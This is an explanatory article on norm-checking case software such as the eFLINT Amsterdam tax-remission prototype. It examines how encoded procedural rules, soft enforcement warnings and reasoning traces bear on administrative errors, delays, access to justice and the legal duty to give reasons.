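# Norm-checking software in public administration: its effects on transparency and access to justice

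## Administrative decisions, procedural norms and access to justice

A norm-checking system is software that represents legal rules formally and reports which steps in a case the rules require or allow and which steps breach them. Researchers have built such systems for public authorities, which must follow many rules when they grant a benefit, refuse a permit or cancel a tax debt. The developers hope that officials will break fewer rules and that citizens will find it easier to learn the reasons for a decision.

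An administrative decision is a ruling by a public authority on one person's rights or duties. The Council of Europe's handbook *The Administration and You* (2024) distinguishes substantive principles, such as equality and proportionality, which concern the quality of a decision, from procedural principles, which concern how an authority reaches it. A procedural norm is therefore a legal rule on how an authority must decide, including by what deadline, through which official, after hearing whom and with what reasons. A duty to ask an applicant for a missing payslip is a procedural norm, whereas the income limit for a tax remission is not, because it determines who gets the remission.

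Access to justice here means a person's practical ability to obtain a correct and timely decision and to have a wrong one corrected. Someone who gets the right decision in three weeks has therefore had access to justice, even if the case never went to court.

### One request, from form to court

In *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool*, Steketee, Verheijen and van Binsbergen (2025) demonstrated an Amsterdam prototype on a small and common kind of case, in which a Dutch resident who cannot pay a municipal tax bill asks the city to cancel it. Dutch law calls this *kwijtschelding*, or remission.

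In the Dutch city of Amersfoort, software already takes part in ordinary decisions on whether to waive municipal taxes. Residents have six weeks from the date on the bill to send in the request form, Gemeente Amersfoort's *Verzoekformulier voor kwijtschelding van gemeentelijke belastingen* (2026), which needs no attachments. The city runs a check, sometimes asks for more data, and writes back with the outcome. The 2024 edition of the form described the check as an automated test that compares data files through the Inlichtingenbureau, an agency that exchanges data for municipalities.

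An authority must gather the facts before it decides, and the first errors can occur at this stage. A data file may be out of date, or the resident may miss the letter asking for more papers. From 1 January 2027, the national rules will state explicitly that a tax collector who does not receive the extra data in time treats the request as incomplete and rejects it, under an amendment in the government gazette (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën van 17 mei 2026*, 2026).

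Someone must also judge whether the facts fall under the legal terms, a step lawyers call qualification. For example, two people at one address may form one household or may be landlord and lodger, and the income limit can depend on which they are.

If the city intends to refuse, the resident should have a chance to respond first. The Council of Europe applies this principle to any decision that affects a person's rights or interests, and adds that the authority should offer another channel where an algorithm cannot take in the facts a person presents. In *Citizens' Right to Information and the Principle of Good Administration*, Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt find that the hearing serves two purposes in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, helping the authority get the facts right and protecting the person concerned. In a remission case, the resident may be the only one who knows that the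 savings in the file were spent on a funeral last month.

The official who signs must be competent, meaning that the law gives them the power to decide. Some organisations also want a second person to approve. This "four-eyes principle" came up when the Amsterdam researchers interviewed seven prospective users at four organisations.

The town of Kampen's guideline on tax collection, published in the Gemeenteblad (2026), the municipal gazette, refers to the deadline rules in the Dutch General Administrative Law Act. An authority that cannot decide in time must name a reasonable new date. It may extend the deadline for deciding an objection or administrative appeal by up to six weeks, and further only in consultation. The guideline limits the penalty for late decisions to listed cases, such as objections about interest on overdue tax, so the town owes no penalty for other late decisions in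 tax collection.

The law requires the authority to explain its decision to the person concerned in an accompanying statement of reasons. Under the Council of Europe's standard, the statement sets out the legal and factual grounds in clear language. If the decision goes against the person, the statement also lists the remedies and their time limits.

A resident who disagrees with a decision can seek review, meaning reconsideration by the authority itself (an objection), a tribunal or a court. Steketee and colleagues treat an objection as a request for a new decision about an earlier case. This is one reason they want the tool to retrieve closed files. It also means that the norms on deadlines, hearing and reasons apply again.

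Remission of municipal taxes is an exception to the usual route of objection and then court. According to the explanatory memorandum to a 2026 tax bill, a paper of the Tweede Kamer (the lower house of the Dutch parliament), a resident whose request the city refuses can only appeal to an administrative body and then, as a last resort, bring a tort claim before the civil court. For national taxes, objection and then appeal to the tax courts, up to the Supreme Court, become available on 1 January 2027. The bill would keep municipal taxes out for now, because the Council for the Judiciary expected thousands of extra cases if both changed at once. Software cannot fix this gap in access to justice, because even a resident with a perfect explanation of a wrong refusal cannot take it to a tax court.

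### Where errors and delays arise

Carelessness can cause errors in any of these steps, but Steketee and colleagues emphasize that laws and their interpretation keep changing, and that officials mostly track the changes by hand. Tax remission is an example. Amsterdam's remission ordinance, *Verordening kwijtschelding gemeentelijke belastingen Amsterdam 2026* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026), is based on two national acts and two national regulations. The city council adopted it on 19 February 2026, retroactive to 1 January, so the rules for the first seven weeks of the year were settled only afterwards. Under the national amendment of May 2026, refusals dated before 1 January 2027 keep the old appeal route, and later ones get the new route, which covers only national taxes. An official or program handling these cases therefore has to work with both sets of rules and choose between them by date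 and type of tax.

A new interpretation can take much longer to put into practice. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit for people with a long-term illness or disability. In July 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled on what counts as "social support" for claimants who need help to deal with other people face to face. According to the Department for Work and Pensions report *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026), the department began applying new guidance to fresh decisions in September 2020, fourteen months later. From September 2021 to November 2025 it went back over old decisions. In one of two groups, it invited about 275,000 people to come forward, and about 4,800 asked for a review. Those reviews, together with checks on about 31,000 terminally ill or deceased claimants, led to some 220 payments. A norm-checking system could not have written the guidance, but once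 it existed, the system could have shown it to every official on the same day.

DWP's data on PIP also indicate the size of the problem, because they follow claims from the assessment to the tribunal. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. Claimants asked for a reconsideration of 20% of them and appealed against 7%. Tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions that reached a hearing, or 3% of all initial decisions. The *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports a similar rate for social security as a whole. Of the decisions the tribunal heard in April to June 2026, it revised 60% in the claimant's favour.

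The 65% figure is probably higher than the true error rate, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, while the 3% figure is probably lower, since some people with wrong decisions never reach a tribunal. The 3% figure also excludes decisions that DWP changed itself. DWP did this in 16% of completed reconsiderations and, before a hearing took place, in 19% of appeals.

Not all of these corrections point to broken procedural norms. In 2019 DWP began to contact claimants during reconsideration to collect more evidence, and the share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, but it suggests that many wrong decisions result from missing facts. A norm-checking system might help by prompting officials to ask for those facts, but weighing the answers is a separate task.

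The median new PIP claim took 18 weeks in April 2026, up from 14 a year earlier. The median reconsideration of a new claim took another 43 days, and the average social security appeal took 37 weeks, according to the tribunal. A claimant who goes through all three stages therefore waits roughly 61 weeks, though this total is imprecise because it adds two medians to a mean. At the end of June 2026, 129,000 social security appeals were open, 63% more than a year before.

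Much of this delay has little to do with how officials handle norms. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, reports in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* that the average social security appeal took 35 weeks in early 2026, up from 18 at the start of 2013. It identifies growth in the underlying applications as a significant driver of demand on tribunals. Staffing also matters. A minister said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), that the Department for Work and Pensions had cleared more Personal Independence Payment reconsiderations than it received since October 2025, while adding decision-making staff. A norm-checking system would shorten these queues only as far as it saves officials time or keeps bad decisions from reaching a tribunal.

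### Three kinds of software

Authorities use several kinds of software on such cases, and evidence about one kind does not simply carry over to another.

Norm-checking systems leave the decision with the official. In the Amsterdam prototype, the official sees which actions comply with the norms and can still take a non-compliant action after confirming a warning.

Rule-executing programs apply fixed rules to data and produce the outcome themselves. The Dutch Tax Administration writes such rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that a computer can process and a lawyer can read. Steketee and colleagues note that RegelSpraak handles complicated tax arithmetic but does not describe powers, rights and duties, which a norm-checking system has to track. A decision is automated when software determines the outcome without an official's own judgment of the case. Amersfoort's file comparison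 would lead to an automated decision if no official looked at the result before the letter went out.

Statistical scoring models estimate something about a person from data about other people. Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt's examples are models that estimate a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment and fraud-detection models that help authorities decide whom to investigate. They treat the output of such models as part of the factual basis of a decision, and distinguish these models from software that applies the law to facts.

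The claim that software makes decisions more transparent applies mainly to norm-checking systems and rule-executing programs. Both contain encoded rules, which are legal rules written in a language that a computer can execute. Both can therefore produce a reasoning trace, a step-by-step record of the facts and rules behind a result. A risk score is not derived from a legal rule, so nobody can check it against the statute.

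The two rule-based kinds are less distinct than they seem. The prototype's tax model contains the income limit as well as the procedure, and an official who always clicks the permitted button is in effect part of a rule-executing program. Encoding a rule may also make it more rigid. When the Dutch finance ministry moved its remission policy into a binding regulation, several respondents to the consultation warned that the norms would harden and leave less room for individual treatment. The ministry replied that officials could still assess each case and that people could still object and appeal. The same concern is stronger with code, especially where the law gives an authority discretion, meaning a choice among several lawful outcomes.

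### The claim and its four links

Steketee and colleagues argue as follows. Officials enforce norms mostly by hand, while the norms, their interpretation and the cases all vary. This causes errors and delays, which limit citizens' access to justice. A tool that keeps officials to the procedural norms and can show the reasoning behind a decision therefore improves access to justice, partly because citizens can better judge whether an objection is worth filing. In support they offer a working prototype, the interviews and user tests of how easy the tool was to use. They did not measure errors, waiting times or what citizens understood, so the claim is a prediction. It depends on four links:

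1. The encoded rules match the law.
2. Officials act on the checks, so errors and delays fall.
3. The reasoning trace reaches citizens as reasons they understand.
4. Citizens use those reasons to get wrong decisions corrected.

A mistake in an encoded rule can affect every case of its type, whereas an official who misreads a rule gets only their own cases wrong. Authorities can look for such mistakes in a shadow run, a trial in which the software processes real cases alongside officials without affecting the outcomes.

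Officials may ignore the software's warnings, in which case nothing improves, or they may trust them too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows that it is wrong. The more closely officials follow the checks, the more damage a wrong rule in the software does.

If the encoded rules are right and officials use the checks well, errors could fall even if no citizen reads the trace. Transparency, however, requires that citizens can understand the trace, and Steketee and colleagues acknowledge that the format of their tool's reasoning "isn't always comprehensible". A clear trace would give case transparency, meaning that a person can learn why their own case was decided as it was. System transparency, the ability of outsiders to examine how the system works for everyone, requires access to the encoded rules and to results across many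 cases.

Judging by the PIP figures, the last link may be hard. Only 34% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal, although tribunals overturned the decision in 65% of the appeals they heard. Some of the people who stopped presumably accepted the outcome, while others may have been too ill or worn out to go on, or may not have realised how good their chances were. Better reasons could help someone notice a mistake, but they would do much less for someone who had already spotted it and could not face another 37 weeks.

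## How a norm-checking case tool works

The Amsterdam prototype has two parts, a case management screen and a reasoner. Officials work in the screen, which shows the applicant's details on the left and buttons on the right. The reasoner is a program that holds all the rules and works out which steps they allow at that moment. The screen repeatedly queries the reasoner for which buttons to show and in which colour, so a developer who edits the rules also changes the screen.

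Developers write the rules in eFLINT, a language that the computer scientist Thomas van Binsbergen and his colleagues have worked on since 2019 and still maintain. The *eflint* page on Hackage, a public software library, lists a new version from August 2026 and 549 downloads in total, which suggests the language has few users. Van Binsbergen also co-wrote the paper on the case tool, so the evidence about the tool comes from the group that built it.

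### Facts, powers and duties

van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *eFLINT*, divide the handling of a legal case into three jobs. Interpretation settles what the legal texts require. Qualification, as in the household example above, settles what the facts of the case amount to in law. Their own example is a raised arm, which is a request to speak in a classroom and a bid at an auction. Assessment then compares the qualified facts with the interpreted rules, and this is the only job that the software does. If an official wrongly records two lodgers as a couple, the reasoner will assess them as a couple.

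The group has kept to this division in other fields. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for checking whether an organisation may use personal data. Privacy experts enter which legal ground applies and whether the people concerned know the purpose, and the software only derives the conclusion.

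An eFLINT model starts with types of facts, such as an applicant's income or whether they have reached pension age. The facts that are true at a given moment make up the state of the case. Some rules derive further facts from that state, and others describe how an action changes it.

The legal concepts come from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who described legal positions as pairs. If one person has a duty to do something, someone else has a claim that they do it. If one person has a power, meaning that they can change another's legal position by acting, the other has a liability, which means only that the change binds them. For example, if an official can cancel a resident's tax bill, the official has a power and the resident has a liability, even though the cancellation would benefit the resident.

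A developer defines a power as a type of act, specifying who performs it, towards whom, under what conditions it is allowed, and which facts it creates or ends. A duty has a holder, a claimant and, optionally, conditions that count as a breach. Acts can create duties and make other acts possible, so the parties' powers and duties change as the case proceeds.

The 2020 paper shows this with a toy example about homework. A child can ask a legal parent for help, which gives the parent a duty to help. Helping ends the duty, and the parent breaches it if the homework falls due first. In the printed session, the user enters that Chloe is David's natural parent. The software adds that she is his legal parent and lists asking for help as an available act. David asks, and Chloe now has a duty to help. The user tries a continuation in which she helps, then returns to the earlier state and tries one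 in which the deadline comes first, and the software reports a violated duty.

eFLINT also has a separate type for physical actions, and a developer can link one to a legal act so that performing the action triggers the act. In the remission model, sending the approval letter triggers the legal act of granting the request. The buttons on the official's screen represent such physical actions. Whoever wrote the model has therefore decided in advance that, in this system, the letter counts as the decision to grant the request.

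Few lawyers could write such a model themselves. van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, describe eFLINT as a language for software experts and its companion, FLINT, as a language for legal experts. The lawyer fills in a form for each act in the legal text, listing its actor, object and results. Software turns the forms into eFLINT code, which a programmer completes. Domain experts at ICTU, an IT organisation within the Dutch government, tried an editor that works this way and found it useful for interpreting laws, but having two languages made it hard for lawyers and programmers to work together.

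### Two applicants and one income limit

Steketee and colleagues published part of the model for the remission of Amsterdam's municipal taxes. One line sets a limit of 1574 under the label "income limit no retirement partner". The code gives no unit, but this is presumably euros a month for a couple below pension age. Another rule allows an official to grant a request if the applicant's income does not exceed the applicable limit. The full model also has a limit on capital.

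Suppose two couples below pension age apply, one with an income of 1,500 and the other with 1,650, and both meet the other conditions. The incomes are invented, but the steps follow the published rules.

| Step | Couple with 1,500 | Couple with 1,650 |
|---|---|---|
| The request comes in | A duty to process the application arises | The same duty arises |
| The official enters the details | 1,500 is below 1,574, so the official may grant the request | 1,650 is above 1,574, so the official may not grant it |
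| The approval button changes colour | Dark blue | Red |
| The official clicks the button | The request counts as granted | The tool asks for confirmation; if the official confirms, the request counts as granted and the tool raises a violation |

Both couples start with the same claim because the request itself creates the duty. They are entitled to have their applications processed, whatever the outcome. The definition of the duty lists the acts that end it.

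The published example attaches no violation condition to this duty, so the software would never report a breach, even if an official left the request untouched for a year. A developer could add a deadline, but eFLINT has no clock of its own. In the 2020 experiments with privacy rules, a separate timer had to signal to the reasoner that time had run out. The gap matters in a demonstration of a tool meant to reduce delays, although it looks fairly easy to fill.

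The income rule only permits the official to grant the request, so an official who turned down the couple with 1,500 would not breach it. To detect a wrongful refusal, the model would need a duty to grant the request, with the applicant as claimant.

The tool offers three answers to every yes-or-no question: true, false and unknown. eFLINT treats most types of fact as closed, so anything nobody has recorded counts as false. If a developer declares a type open, its value stays unknown until someone enters it, and the reasoner stops and prompts for it when a rule depends on it. The remission model declares "pension age reached" as open. If the type were closed, the software would assess a pensioner whose age nobody had entered as a younger person, possibly against the wrong limit, without alerting the official that information was missing.

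A smaller problem is that eFLINT works with whole numbers, so the developer has to round an income of 1,574.40 or count in cents. Rounding down makes the couple eligible and rounding up does not, so someone has to find out which the law requires.

If the city raises the limit to 1,700, a developer changes one number in the model, and the approval button for the couple with 1,650 turns from red to blue. If the limit drops to 1,450 instead, the button for the couple with 1,500 turns red. Nobody has to reprogram the screen in either case. The developers emphasize this adaptability, which is reasonable given how often the remission rules change.

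Deciding which cases should get the new number is harder. The tool runs a separate reasoner for each case and records which version of the model the case uses. New cases get the latest version, while open cases stay on the old one, because changing the rules mid-case can have unwanted effects. However, the rules that legally apply do not always depend on when an official opened the file. Amsterdam's 2026 ordinance dates from February but applies from 1 January, so a case opened in January would have stayed on the old rules until someone intervened.

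A developer can safely change a simple number, such as the income limit, in a running case. Renaming or deleting a type of fact is riskier because the saved case may still refer to it, which can make the application malfunction. Steketee and colleagues say the tool needs a way to convert old cases to new models, as databases have. Van Binsbergen and colleagues had still not demonstrated one in 2026.

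### Why the tool warns and does not block

A red button that still works is a form of soft enforcement. The case tool only shows the violation and leaves people to decide what to do about it. The 2020 paper describes other systems that block a forbidden action before it happens, or respond afterwards, for example by notifying an authority that can impose a penalty.

The 2026 paper gives several reasons why no system can rule out every violation in advance. People disagree about what a norm means, and two norms can conflict in the same case. The details of a case may call for a different reading of the norm or of the facts. Some obligations require a person to do something that software cannot force, or that the designers deliberately leave to the person's choice. The paper concludes that the system must allow violations to occur and make them visible so that someone can respond.

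In early versions of the language, a user who wanted a forbidden act to take effect had to force it with a special command. Since the third version, acts always take effect, even forbidden ones. The designers made this change to separate permission from power, because someone who lacks permission to do something may still be able to do it with legal consequences. In the example, the official breaks a rule by sending an approval letter to the couple with 1,650, but the model still treats their request as granted.

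This design is sensible because the field is full of exceptions. That couple might spend a third of its income repaying a debt, for example, and the official might think the city should help. Locking the button instead of turning it red would make the income limit an absolute rule and leave the official no room for judgment.

A justified exception and a mistake look the same in the records. In the original design of the screen, an official who took a forbidden step had to give a reason. Steketee and colleagues describe a confirmation prompt in the later version, but they do not mention a place to enter a reason. A supervisor who finds ten violations would have to ask the official about each one.

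eFLINT also has no explicit way to rank conflicting norms. It treats an act as forbidden whenever the conditions for permission fail, so a hardship clause turns the button blue only if a developer has already written it into those conditions. Otherwise the official who applies the clause correctly gets a warning. If this happens often, officials may learn to click through warnings without reading them.

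### What the trace contains

If the official confirmed the forbidden approval, the reasoning trace for the couple with 1,650 would show the facts entered, the duty to process the application, the approval letter, the granted request and the violation, in the order they arose. Van Binsbergen and colleagues claimed in their 2020 paper that such a trace shows when a violation occurred and who was responsible, and makes it possible to reproduce and explain the entire decision process.

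The first half of that claim is better supported than the second. In the homework session, the software lists the fact that the user typed (Chloe is David's natural parent) next to the fact that it derived (she is his legal parent), in the same format and with no indication that the second follows from the first. A reader can work out the connection between two facts about a family, but this would be much harder with the rules for a tax remission.

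By 2026, eFLINT's developers had acknowledged that neither of its two existing implementations could report how a fact came to be true or false. Van Binsbergen and colleagues call that information essential for explaining decisions. It is difficult to produce because many conclusions rest on the absence of a fact, so the software would have to explain why the fact was absent. Facts can also come either from a rule that applies now or from an action several steps earlier, and the two interact.

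For the remission, the missing part is what an applicant would most want to see. Suppose the city refuses the couple with an income of 1,650. A useful explanation would be that they have a partner and have not reached pension age, that the limit of 1,574 therefore applies, and that their income is 76 too high. They could then check each step, and might notice that the city had counted a one-off payment as income. A list of changes in the state of the case does not give them this chain of reasoning. Unsurprisingly, Steketee and colleagues found the format hard to understand in places. Whether even a complete chain would satisfy the duty to give reasons is a separate legal question.

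The trace also lacks references to the law. FLINT links each form to the legal passage behind it, but these links do not carry over to eFLINT, so the tool cannot show which article forbids a step. The developers plan to extend eFLINT so that the model includes these references.

### Languages that compute the outcome

Some rule languages, such as the Dutch Tax Administration's RegelSpraak, serve a different purpose. A chain of software translates RegelSpraak rules into code. The developers claim that each executable rule has a single unambiguous result, according to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing that publishes profiles of legal software.

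Catala does similar work for statutes that contain calculations. Programmers write the code next to the legal text it implements. According to COHUBICOL, Catala's main focus is French tax legislation. The language follows the usual structure of statutes, in which a general rule is followed by exceptions that override it. *Catala* (2021) reports that the language was used for complex sections of the US tax code and for French family benefits. It also presents a machine-checked proof that the method for translating Catala into ordinary code is correct. The proof does not show that the programmer understood the statute.

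A Catala program takes a household's income and size and returns an amount. It does not represent an official's permissions or a citizen's right to a decision. For a remission, Catala or RegelSpraak could calculate how much of the tax bill the city should cancel, while eFLINT could keep track of who may cancel it, what has to happen first and who is owed an answer. A city would probably want both functions, and the Amsterdam model already combines them to some extent, since the income limit determines whether the approval button is blue.

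### Interviews and user tests

Verheijen (2024) carried out the interviews and user tests behind the tool for a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Automating Compliance in Government Organisations using eFLINT*. Her seven interviewees either handled cases or turned laws and policies into working procedures and software. Five of them already knew eFLINT to some degree, so the group was probably more receptive to the tool than staff at an average tax office would be.

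The interviews support the developers' account of the problem, at least as an impression from practice. One participant said that colleagues know too little about the relevant norms and how to apply them, which leads to mistakes and missed deadlines. Most participants used systems that flag approaching deadlines with a traffic light, and they wanted to keep this feature. Almost all wanted links to the legal sources. Some participants saw less use for the tool because software already did much of their work. The organisations also differed widely. One participant handled a single type of request, while others had hundreds of processes with slightly different steps.

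Six of the seven then tried a prototype, which covered an income allowance from the city of Utrecht rather than the Amsterdam tax rules. The model determined whether an applicant qualified and for how much, and the official could overrule it. Verheijen gave the participants an invented applicant (30 years old, single, living in Utrecht with a child at home, income 1,000) and asked them to think aloud while they did four tasks. The first test went so badly that she postponed the others until the prototype was more developed, and the first participant came back to repeat the test.

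The first task was to create the case. One participant noticed that the applicant lived in Utrecht but that nothing showed she was registered there, and chose "unknown" for that question. The model then allowed no action. "Unknown" was legally the most careful answer anyone gave, since living somewhere and being registered there are different facts. The software was right to withhold approval, but it should then have shown which fact was missing so that the official could ask for it. Verheijen had the participant change the answer so that the test could continue.

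The second task was to find out whether a violation had occurred in an existing case, which is the main purpose of a norm-checking system. All participants seemed unsure whether they had succeeded. They saw a warning sign, but clicking on it gave no explanation, and some looked elsewhere.

For the third task, they changed the applicant's details so that she no longer had a child at home. Everyone managed the change, but some did not notice that it had altered which actions were allowed. An official who corrects a detail late in a case could then take a step that the corrected facts no longer allow. Verheijen had predicted this problem and the trouble with the warning sign when she walked through the tasks herself.

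In the fourth task, all the participants managed to carry out an action in the case with the nearest deadline. However, most of them thought a red clock meant that the deadline had passed, when it meant that the deadline was very close. Nobody used the list of open actions, which was meant to serve as a to-do list.

All participants called the prototype a step in the right direction, but only a few saw a use for its current version in their own work. One thought it could support inexperienced colleagues.

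The version that users tested did not warn them before a forbidden action, ask for a reason or show why the action was forbidden. The developers later added the confirmation prompt, which soft enforcement depends on, but Steketee and colleagues report no user tests of the newer version.

Apart from the links to legal sources, the newer version still lacked several functions that the interviewees had asked for. Users could not simulate the consequences of a new rule before it took effect, although other eFLINT experiments have built part of this function. The tool also could not assign powers to different roles, check whether the official who clicked the button was competent to decide, or require a second person's approval. Closed cases remained available, but the tool had no rules on who could open them.

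No citizens took part in the interviews or the tests. Verheijen asked only officials and software specialists how much of a case a client can see. The tool was not used to decide any real cases in these studies, and van Binsbergen and colleagues still list it as a proof of concept in their 2026 overview.

One eFLINT system in daily use is a Dutch data-exchange platform that went live in October 2025. The software checks whether transactions between organisations comply with privacy law and the platform's own rules. Its model had 1,543 lines of code in April 2026, which shows that eFLINT can handle a sizeable set of real rules. However, the platform does not decide anyone's benefits or taxes.

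The platform also runs on a newer and faster implementation than the case tool. On the most complex of four test scenarios, the newer implementation took 3.7 seconds and the original took 19.5. A city could not simply switch to the newer one, because it does not yet support open types, which the case tool needs for its "unknown" answers, or the distinction between physical and legal actions, which the tool needs for its buttons.

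## When a record of reasoning counts as giving reasons

Steketee and colleagues expect the reasoning trace to help citizens judge whether to object. It can do this only if it is complete, contains the actual ground of the decision, and gives citizens the information they need in a form they understand. Running the software cannot settle whether a trace meets these conditions, because that depends on what the law counts as a reason.

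### What authorities have to explain

Article 41(2)(c) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Its wording binds only EU bodies, but Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt explain that the Court of Justice applies the underlying principle to national authorities when they apply EU law. The court expects the reasons to state the facts and the decisive legal considerations, and to respond to relevant counterarguments. The more a decision harms someone, the more specific the reasons have to be. In one judgment the court found that general justifications from a predetermined list of grounds were not specific enough. This matters for software design because the easiest way to build a refusal letter is from a menu of standard grounds.

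Remission of a municipal tax is mostly a matter of national law, so the national duty to give reasons matters more. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act is a useful example because it has special rules for automation. The 2021 version from the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, the federal justice ministry, requires a written or electronic decision to state the main factual and legal grounds that led the authority to it (section 39(1)). Where the authority had discretion, the reasons should also show the considerations the authority started from.

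Section 39(2) lists exceptions to the duty to give reasons. An authority that grants a request need not give reasons unless the decision interferes with someone else's rights. Another exception covers authorities that issue many similar decisions, or issue decisions "with the help of automatic equipment", but only if the circumstances of the individual case do not call for reasons. Using a computer therefore does not by itself remove the duty. A refusal that depends on whether two people are a couple would hardly qualify.

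Still, "with the help of" is a broad phrase. The Act has a separate provision for fully automated decisions, so the exception could also cover a letter that software produces after an official has made the decision. A German authority could install a tool whose developers promise transparency and then cite the tool as a ground for omitting the reasons. The exception presumably exists to spare authorities from writing thousands of near-identical explanations, and that justification is much weaker when a program can generate them.

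The Act also relaxes the duty to hear people by letting an authority skip the hearing for automated decisions if the individual case does not require one. However, an authority that uses automatic equipment must consider relevant facts the person provides that the automatic procedure would miss. The Bavarian counterpart, Gesetze Bayern's *BayVwVfG*, also contains the exception to the duty to give reasons. According to a progress report by the Bundesregierung (2026), the Bundestag passed changes to the federal Act on 21 May 2026, including a move from written form to text form.

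### Legal and causal explanations

The duty to give reasons requires a legal explanation, which names the norm and the facts and shows why the facts fall under the norm. Suppose the couple with an income of 1,650 asks why the city refused their request. A lawyer would answer that the limit for a couple below pension age is 1,574, that both partners' incomes count, and that together they have 1,650. An engineer might instead answer that the official entered the income, the reasoner evaluated a condition as false and the button turned red. This is a causal explanation, which describes how the software ran.

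Some administrative lawyers conclude that an authority can give proper reasons without disclosing how its software works. An official who refuses a benefit must justify the refusal under the law but need not explain the brain processes that led to it, and the person can contest the justification in court. On this view, the same standard should apply whether a person or software drafted the decision, and the authority remains responsible for answering questions about it in ordinary language. A full causal account of the decision could be accurate but still useless, because it might not connect the decision to a legal basis.

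The comparison with the brain works for a statistical model, whose internal numbers are not legal statements. It is much weaker for encoded rules, which is the best argument for disclosing the code as well. An encoded income limit is somebody's reading of the ordinance, so it resembles an internal guideline more than a neuron. If the developer forgot an exception for couples who are repaying a debt, the refusal letter would still contain the right article, income and limit, and nothing in it would look wrong. The couple could discover the exception by reading the ordinance, but they would not learn that the software had left it out of every other case too.

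The Court of Justice has moved some way towards this position. In a case on the automated processing of air passengers' data, it held that people must be able to understand how the assessment criteria and the program work, so that they can decide with full knowledge whether to go to court. Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt think the ruling is likely to affect the right to reasons more generally. They expect the Court to require reasons to include at least the types of personal data used, the output, how the system works, the criteria it applies, the legal considerations and the available remedies.

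Some scholars want authorities to disclose the algorithm's design, the underlying data and the effect of errors in individual variables. Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt object that these demands have little basis in the legal sources the court uses, and that the right of access to the file never included a description of how paper-based authorities gathered their facts. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli compares legal systems and finds that countries also disagree about access to source code, particularly when a private company owns it.

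The argument for publishing the code of norm-checking systems is strong, but it concerns system transparency. An adviser, a court or an auditor could use the code to find the missing exception. The couple would still need a letter that explains their own case.

The eFLINT trace falls somewhere between a causal and a legal explanation. It lists events in the order they happened, as a causal explanation would, but many of those events have legal content, such as a duty arising or a violation occurring. If it also included references to the law and the chain of derivation, it could supply much of a legal explanation, but it would still have a gap where the official enters the facts.

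### Two people at one address

After her divorce, a woman rents a room from an old friend. They have no written contract, she pays him 400 a month, and they usually eat together. Suppose the rules treat two people as partners, and add their incomes together, if they live at the same address and look after each other. Her own income is low enough for a tax remission, but their combined income is too high.

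The official looks at the file and records that the woman has a partner. The software then selects the limit for couples, adds the two incomes and marks a remission as not permitted. Every step after the official's entry is on record, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The woman accepts the arithmetic and disputes only the entry, but the record does not show whether the official asked about the rent, what she replied, or why the shared meals counted for more than the 400 a month.

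The rule in this example is open-textured, which means its words clearly apply to some cases but do not settle every case. A married couple with a joint account clearly look after each other, and two students with locks on their bedroom doors and separate shelves in the fridge clearly do not. The woman and her friend are somewhere in between.

A developer could replace the single question about a partner with several narrower ones, such as whether there is a contract, a joint account or a realistic rent. The trace would then show more of the official's thinking. However, someone would still have to judge what a realistic rent is and decide in advance how the answers combine. If a missing contract is decisive in the model, the outcome depends on paperwork, even though the rule is about how people live.

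The household question is whether the facts meet a legal condition. Discretion begins once that is settled, for example when a hardship clause allows an official to cancel a bill even though the person's income is too high. Section 35a of the German Act allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An open-textured term does not always rule out full automation, because German courts usually decide for themselves what such a term means and leave the authority a margin only in exceptional cases. Conticelli reports that Spanish regions such as Catalonia and Andalusia likewise restrict full automation to decisions without discretion.

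The Amsterdam tool keeps an official in charge, so it would pass this test, but it records discretion badly. An official who refuses to make a hardship exception leaves the red approval button unclicked, which raises no violation and prompts no request for confirmation. The trace is therefore the same whether or not the official considered hardship. Under a rule like section 39(1), the considerations behind that choice belong in the statement of reasons. If the official does make the exception, the tool records a violation, although German law would not normally require reasons for granting the request.

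A partial remedy would be to require the official to enter the evidence and a short justification with each contested fact. Some laws already require something similar. Under Australia's Acts Interpretation Act, for example, when another law calls for written reasons, the decision-maker has to state what they found on each important factual point and which evidence led them there. For a related part of the problem, van Binsbergen and colleagues in the eFLINT group describe a data structure that stores several interpretations of a norm and links pieces of code to the legal sources. It could show the woman which reading of "partner" the city uses, but not why the official thought that she and her friend fitted it.

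### Reasons invented afterwards

A person who objects to a refusal argues against the reasons in the letter, and that work is wasted if the authority can produce a different reason at the hearing. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) traces how courts have responded. The US Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that courts review only the grounds an agency invoked when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not add a new one. The court wanted to hold agencies to account and to spare people from having to contest reasons that keep changing. The EU's Court of Justice similarly requires a statement of reasons to disclose the reasoning that the institution followed. It treats a missing or inadequate statement as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

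German law gives authorities more time, letting them supply missing reasons until the end of the last court stage that examines the facts. A person who missed the deadline for a challenge because the reasons were missing is not considered at fault for the delay. But a court will not annul a decision over a procedural error alone if the error obviously did not affect the outcome. A resident who proves that the city gave no reasons may therefore still be left with the refusal. Section 39 requires authorities to give the reasons that led to the decision, so a late statement ought to report the original grounds, but this is hard to check without a record made at the time.

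A trace is most valuable here because the software records the facts and steps as the case proceeds. If the authority argued a year later that the woman's savings were the problem, it would have to explain why only her friend's income appears in the record. If the official first entered "no partner" and changed it to "yes" shortly before the refusal, a reviewer should also be able to see the change and ask about it.

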